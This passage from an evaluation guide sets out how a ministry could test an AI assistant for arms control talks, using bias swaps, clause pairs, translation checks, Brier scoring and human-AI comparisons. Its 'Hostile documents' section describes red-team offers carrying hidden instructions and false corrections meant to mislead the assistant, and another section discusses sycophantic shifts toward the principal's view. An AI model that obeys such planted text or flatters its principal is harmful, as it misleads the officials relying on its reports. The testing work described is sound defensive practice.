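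A ministry will have far fewer cases. Suppose it runs 200 pairs of identical offers and the verdict changes with the name in 24 of them, or 12 percent. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.045,

so the true rate is probably between about 7.5 and 16.5 percent. That is precise enough to show that there is a problem, but not to say whether an assistant that scored 10 percent would be any better.

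Some of the 24 changes may have nothing to do with the name. Models often answer differently when asked the same thing twice, so the tester also needs pairs of identical prompts. If the verdict changes in 10 percent of those, a 12 percent rate for swapped names is weak evidence of bias. The direction of the changes also matters. Twelve in each direction would look like noise, but if 20 of the 24 went against the adversary, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin lands heads at least 20 times in 24 flips less than once in a thousand tries.

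The interval is also valid only if the 200 pairs come from 200 separate offers. Ten rewordings of each of 20 offers would make 200 pairs, but an assistant that misreads one version will probably misread the other nine. To deal with this, Jensen and colleagues averaged the answers to each scenario and counted it once.

The main weakness of the author swap is that a government's record may justify a different verdict on the same proposal. Asking the assistant separately what the terms forbid helps, but even then a phrase like "the western region" may make no sense when the proposal is attributed to an island.

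Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tried to solve this problem by giving every test a reference point. They used 722 records from the UN Security Council and four fairly old models. In one test, they took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which permanent member was most likely to have cast it. The models most often named Russia. No member had vetoed these resolutions, so Choi and colleagues count this as bias. But Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member since the Cold War, so a well-informed person might also name Russia.

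Another of their tests has a firmer reference point because it scores the model against real votes. The model votes as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that failed. A ministry could do something similar by asking the assistant which clauses a state accepted in past talks and checking the answers against the record, provided the record is secret enough to have stayed out of the model's training data.

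### Changing the principal's opinion

The tester keeps the offer the same and changes the principal's stated opinion of it. The principal calls the offer a bluff in one version, calls it sincere in another, and gives no opinion in a third. Adding versions in which another official holds the opinion helps separate flattery from ordinary learning, as Atwell and colleagues did in BASIL. The score is how far the assistant's probability that the offer is sincere moves between versions, so nobody needs to know whether it was sincere.

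An assistant could get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy by never changing its estimate, so some versions of the test need to include a new fact, such as a cable reporting that the counterpart has pulled launchers back from the border. Suppose one assistant's estimate stays at 40 percent whatever it receives, while another's goes to 44 percent when it receives the principal's opinion and 65 percent when it receives the cable. The second assistant is slightly sycophantic but much more useful because it responds to evidence.

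The tester should put the opinion in ministry memos and standing instructions as well as in the question.

### Pairs that differ in one clause

A tester can write two offers that differ in one place and ask the assistant what each one allows. The answers should differ if, and only if, the change affects what the offer allows. This test is probably the easiest to build, and it most closely resembles the work of reading an offer.

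| Original wording | Changed wording | Should the reading change? |
|---|---|---|
| "will not deploy new" missiles | "will not deploy" missiles | Yes, since missiles already in place may now count |
| "ready to consider" visits | "will accept" visits | Yes, a discussion becomes a commitment |
| "at agreed places" | "at any place in the region" | Yes, the host loses its veto over locations |
| "three visits a year" | "three visits annually" | No |
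| "For the duration of the talks" | "While the talks last" | No |

The test includes harmless changes to detect an assistant that flags everything. Suppose there are 100 important changes and 100 harmless ones. An assistant that flags all 200 finds every important change but is useless. One that flags 92 of the important changes and 8 of the harmless ones would save an analyst a good deal of time.

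No one seems to have published this test on arms control texts. The nearest evidence comes from the studies of missing lines and medical notes, in which models were much better at noticing additions than omissions. The ministry should score deleted clauses separately, because a good average could hide a poor result on them.

In real talks, the counterpart usually rewrites the whole paragraph, so a change is harder to find than in these pairs. A good score is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the assistant with comparisons.

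### Checking the translation

For the translation test, bilingual specialists compare the assistant's version with the original and mark each error and its severity. They should also mark some human translations, without being told which ones are human, so that the ministry can tell whether five errors in a long annex is a poor result or a normal one. At least two specialists should mark each offer's translation, because experts disagree and some of their disagreements will reveal ambiguities in the offer itself.

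Translating the text back into the original language is no substitute, because a second model may well turn a wrong "place" back into *razmeshchat*, which matches the original. The same can happen with *weishe* and "deterrence". Two models trained on similar text are likely to share many such word pairings.

Contamination affects this test too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) looked for signs that seven models had trained on well-known multilingual test sets. On one older set, its method flagged 67.9 percent of model-language pairs. Methods for detecting contamination can disagree sharply. On another set, earlier methods had flagged all seven models, but the study's method flagged only 1.2 percent of pairs. For some languages, one translated test set is the only public evidence of how good a model is, so contamination of that set would leave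 no reliable public evidence.

Choosing test material by date is a simpler safeguard. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) used only test material released after the training cutoff or public release of each model it examined. A ministry can do the same with recent diplomatic notes. Signed treaties are a poor choice because the model may have been trained on the official English version and reproduce it instead of translating.

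### Hostile documents

In this test, some of the ministry's staff play the counterpart and write offers and annexes that contain traps: hidden instructions, false corrections, or conditions placed where a summary is likely to omit them. Each document also has a version without the trap. The assistant fails if the trap changes its report to the principal and the assistant gives no warning.

Suppose the assistant gets through 60 doctored offers without a failure. This sounds impressive, but if its true failure rate were 5 percent, it would still have a 4.6 percent chance of passing all 60 (0.95⁶⁰). The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean results is

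1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*,

which is about 5 percent for 60 cases. To get the limit down to 1 percent, the ministry needs about 300 clean results.

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't rule out many errors in the whole, as Pozniak and Sania's literature search shows. They checked 500 of the records that their keyword filter would have rejected and found no relevant papers. If those 500 were a random sample, up to 0.6 percent of the roughly 78,500 rejected records, or about 470 papers, could still be relevant. The true number is probably far lower because the filter looked for the obvious terms, but the check alone can't show that.

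The formula assumes that future offers will resemble the test cases, but a hostile counterpart will pick the version most likely to work. Suppose 59 of the 60 documents never mislead the assistant and one misleads it nine times out of ten. The average failure rate is only 1.5 percent, but a counterpart who uses that one document will usually succeed. The ministry should therefore repeat each attack several times and report the result for the worst document along with the average. The test team should also be free to adapt its documents after seeing how the assistant responds. A pass would still show only that this team didn't find a way to mislead the assistant.

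### Talks in which someone knows the truth

In role play, testers have a record of the other side's real intention, which they usually can't get from archives. Retired diplomats or officials from another department could play the other side. Each draws a card that determines whether their government intends to keep its promise, then writes an offer and answers questions about it. The assistant reads the exchange and estimates the probability that the promise is sincere.

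The usual way to grade such probabilities is the Brier score. If *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 when the promise was sincere and 0 when it wasn't, the score for one case is (*p* − *y*)². The final score is the average over all the cases, and lower is better.

| Assistant's probability that the promise is sincere | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Sincere | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | Bluff | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
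| 30% | Bluff | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| | Average | 0.163 |

An assistant has to score better than someone who always answers with the base rate, which is the share of promises in the test cases that were sincere. Suppose the assistant averaged 0.163 over a large set of cases in which only 20 percent of the promises were sincere. That is better than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50 percent" every time. But someone who answered "20 percent" every time, without reading the cases, would score 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, slightly better than the assistant.

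Contamination can distort a comparison of Brier scores, where lower is better. Li and colleagues gave two models the same questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data probably covered the answers, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended that September, scored 0.204. The two were about equally good on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data.

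The closest experiment with human players used the games of Diplomacy studied by Wongkamjan and colleagues. Of the 842 messages players had marked as lies, the researchers classified only 24 as withholding information. Diplomats probably leave things out far more often than they lie outright, so the cards in an arms control exercise should call for many omissions.

Models can also play the counterpart, which makes it practical to run hundreds of rounds. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model announced an action and separately chose the one it would take, so the program recorded every bluff. It also recorded each side's forecast of the other's next move. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had changed. An arms control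 version could include a missile unit that breaks a freeze by mistake, to test whether the assistant treats every violation as bad faith.

In a role-play test, a model playing a liar will lie the way models lie, which may be unusually easy for the assistant to detect. Human players are more realistic, but they have no army to satisfy and nothing at stake once the game ends. The test's designers also choose how many players bluff. An assistant tuned to a game in which half the players bluff will be badly calibrated if four-fifths of real negotiators do. Good results in role play would be some evidence that the assistant can weigh signs of sincerity, but only weak evidence that its probabilities about a real government are accurate.

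### People, the model, and both together

The tests so far examine the assistant alone, but the principal will receive work that an analyst and the assistant did together. The ministry should therefore compare the results of an analyst alone, the assistant alone, and an analyst using the assistant on the same offers.

People and AI together don't necessarily do best. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from many fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results: on average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI raised performance by 0.46 where people were better to begin with, while adding a person lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for doing better than the person alone and "synergy"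 for doing better than both.

Suppose analysts find 70 percent of the dropped conditions in a set of offers, the assistant finds 90 percent, and analysts with the assistant find 82 percent. The assistant has helped the analysts, but they are also rejecting some of its correct warnings. The ministry might then require every warning to stay in the cable, with the analyst's objection beside it. Analysts may well be better than the assistant at judging the counterpart's motives, and if so, the review gives some reason to expect that working together will help. But most of the experiments it covers used older AI and had clear right answers, so it can't be used to predict which pattern a delegation will see.

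In a small but feasible test, twenty analysts would each read twelve offers, six alone and six with the assistant, assigned at random for each analyst. Each offer would get about ten readings with the assistant and ten without. But twelve offers is still a small sample, and analysts who know they are being tested will probably check the assistant more carefully than they would late at night during a negotiating round. Planting a few known errors in routine training exercises would show more accurately how carefully they normally check it, as long as nobody can mistake an exercise for a real cable.

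### Who runs the tests, and how often

The best test material is classified, so most outside researchers can't use it. The ministry's own analysts could run the tests, but the office that bought the assistant has an incentive to pass it. A separate team with security clearance would be better, perhaps from the intelligence service's review staff or a government AI institute. Pozniak and Sania suggest secure "sandboxes", where auditors can examine a system without taking anything away, and synthetic scenarios for people without clearance.

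The test results also need to be kept confidential, because a list of the offers that fooled the assistant would show a counterpart how to fool it again. Publishing the test cases would also let future models train on them. A small state with five diplomats in Geneva can't build a full set of tests, but it could share invented cases privately with allies and write a few dozen of its own in the language it needs most.

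A passing result applies only to the system that was tested. Jensen and colleagues say that their results hold for the specific model versions they evaluated, and that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools needs its own tests. The ministry should retest when the vendor updates the model or when its own staff change the standing instructions or the search software. Freezing the version during a negotiating round is safer, if the vendor allows it. If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it decides when to update.

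Small samples make it hard to notice that an update has made the assistant worse. Suppose the old version changed its verdict in 12 percent of 200 author swaps, and the new one does so in 18 percent of 200 different pairs. The 6-point difference could be due to chance, because its 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to +13. Running both versions on the same pairs usually gives a clearer answer, because the tester can see which verdicts changed. The ministry should keep a fixed, secret set of pairs for this purpose and add new cases every year.

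### Pass marks

One overall score would be misleading, since an assistant might translate very well but judge motives badly. The pass mark should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily a person can catch it. The marks below are only illustrations, because no ministry seems to have published its own.

| Job | Possible pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | No unmarked error in the words that create obligations, in 300 test clauses | One wrong verb can change the deal |
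| Summary | No dropped condition in 60 offers, with a person still checking each summary | A clean result still allows a 5% failure rate |
| Comparison with past positions | Finds 95% of important changes and flags no more than 20% of harmless ones | A false alarm costs a minute, a missed change may cost much more |
| Judging seriousness | Beats the base rate and unaided analysts in role play, and then supplies arguments only | No test shows that its probabilities hold for real states |

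The acceptable error rate also depends on what the user would rely on without the assistant. A mission with no Persian speaker might sensibly use an assistant that makes one serious error in 50 clauses if the mission would otherwise rely on the counterpart's own English version. A foreign ministry with ten Persian linguists shouldn't accept that error rate without review.

Some critics would object to using benchmarks at all. Pozniak and Sania raise the possibility that benchmarks "flatten" political judgement by turning a contested question into a number and obscuring human responsibility. This is a serious objection to any score for how well an assistant judges whether an offer is sincere. Two experienced diplomats may disagree about an offer because they value peace and risk differently, and an answer key would only record which view the test writers preferred. Benchmarks also tend to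 leave out things such as the slow building of trust, which can matter as much as the terms.

The objection is much weaker against a test of whether a summary dropped the word "new". Pozniak and Sania accept that ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would be useless, and they defend only narrow tests with a responsible person in charge. That seems right, though narrow scores can still mislead. An official who hears that the assistant "passed at 95 percent" may forget that the score was only for comparing clauses. Where experts disagree about the right answer, testers can keep both answers and give the assistant credit for reporting the disagreement.

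### What a small archive can certify

Ministries looking for real material can start with existing datasets. Arms Control Today's *A New Arms Control Tool* (2026) describes a data platform, built at Uppsala University in Sweden, that covers 129 arms control agreements since 1817 and classifies their contents in detail. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists separate datasets on agreements, on weapons and facilities, on how parties verify compliance, and on links between agreements.

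A tester could make pairs of texts that differ in one clause by taking a real inspection clause and changing the notice period, then check whether the assistant reports the changed figure or the original one from its training data. The Uppsala classification could serve as a partial answer key for questions such as whether a treaty allows inspections.

A collection of agreements would be much less useful for judging offers, because it leaves out the proposals that went nowhere, including most of the bluffs. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* provides a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they exist, so it includes some failures. A project at the University of Halle, described on ACGO's *Projects* page, is classifying what state representatives say in negotiating forums, which is closer to what an assistant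 would read.

None of these sources appears to record whether a government was sincere, and what happened later is a poor guide to sincerity. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of the Uppsala data, covering 128 agreements, to study why states sign treaties but don't ratify them. They found that treaty design explained very little, and they suspect domestic politics. For example, the United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. A tester who scored that signature as a bluff would be treating the senators' votes as evidence of the president's intentions.

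Suppose a ministry manages to collect 30 real offers with good records from both sides. If the assistant misses an important condition in six of them, its true failure rate on offers like these is probably between 8 and 39 percent. Even 8 percent is too high for unsupervised use, so 30 offers are enough to reject a bad assistant. But if the assistant misses no important conditions, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent. The offers would also come mostly from a few countries and decades, and a new counterpart may write quite differently.

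A test on thirty offers can't show that the assistant's probabilities are accurate either. Suppose it gave six of them a 20 percent chance of being sincere, and one turned out to be. That result fits the forecast, but if the true chance had been 50 percent, one or none of the six would still have been sincere about 11 percent of the time. Telling a true chance of 20 percent from one of 50 percent with any confidence would take several times as many offers rated at 20 percent, and telling 20 from 30 would take hundreds. By comparison, the Uppsala platform has only 129 agreements, covering more than two centuries of arms control.
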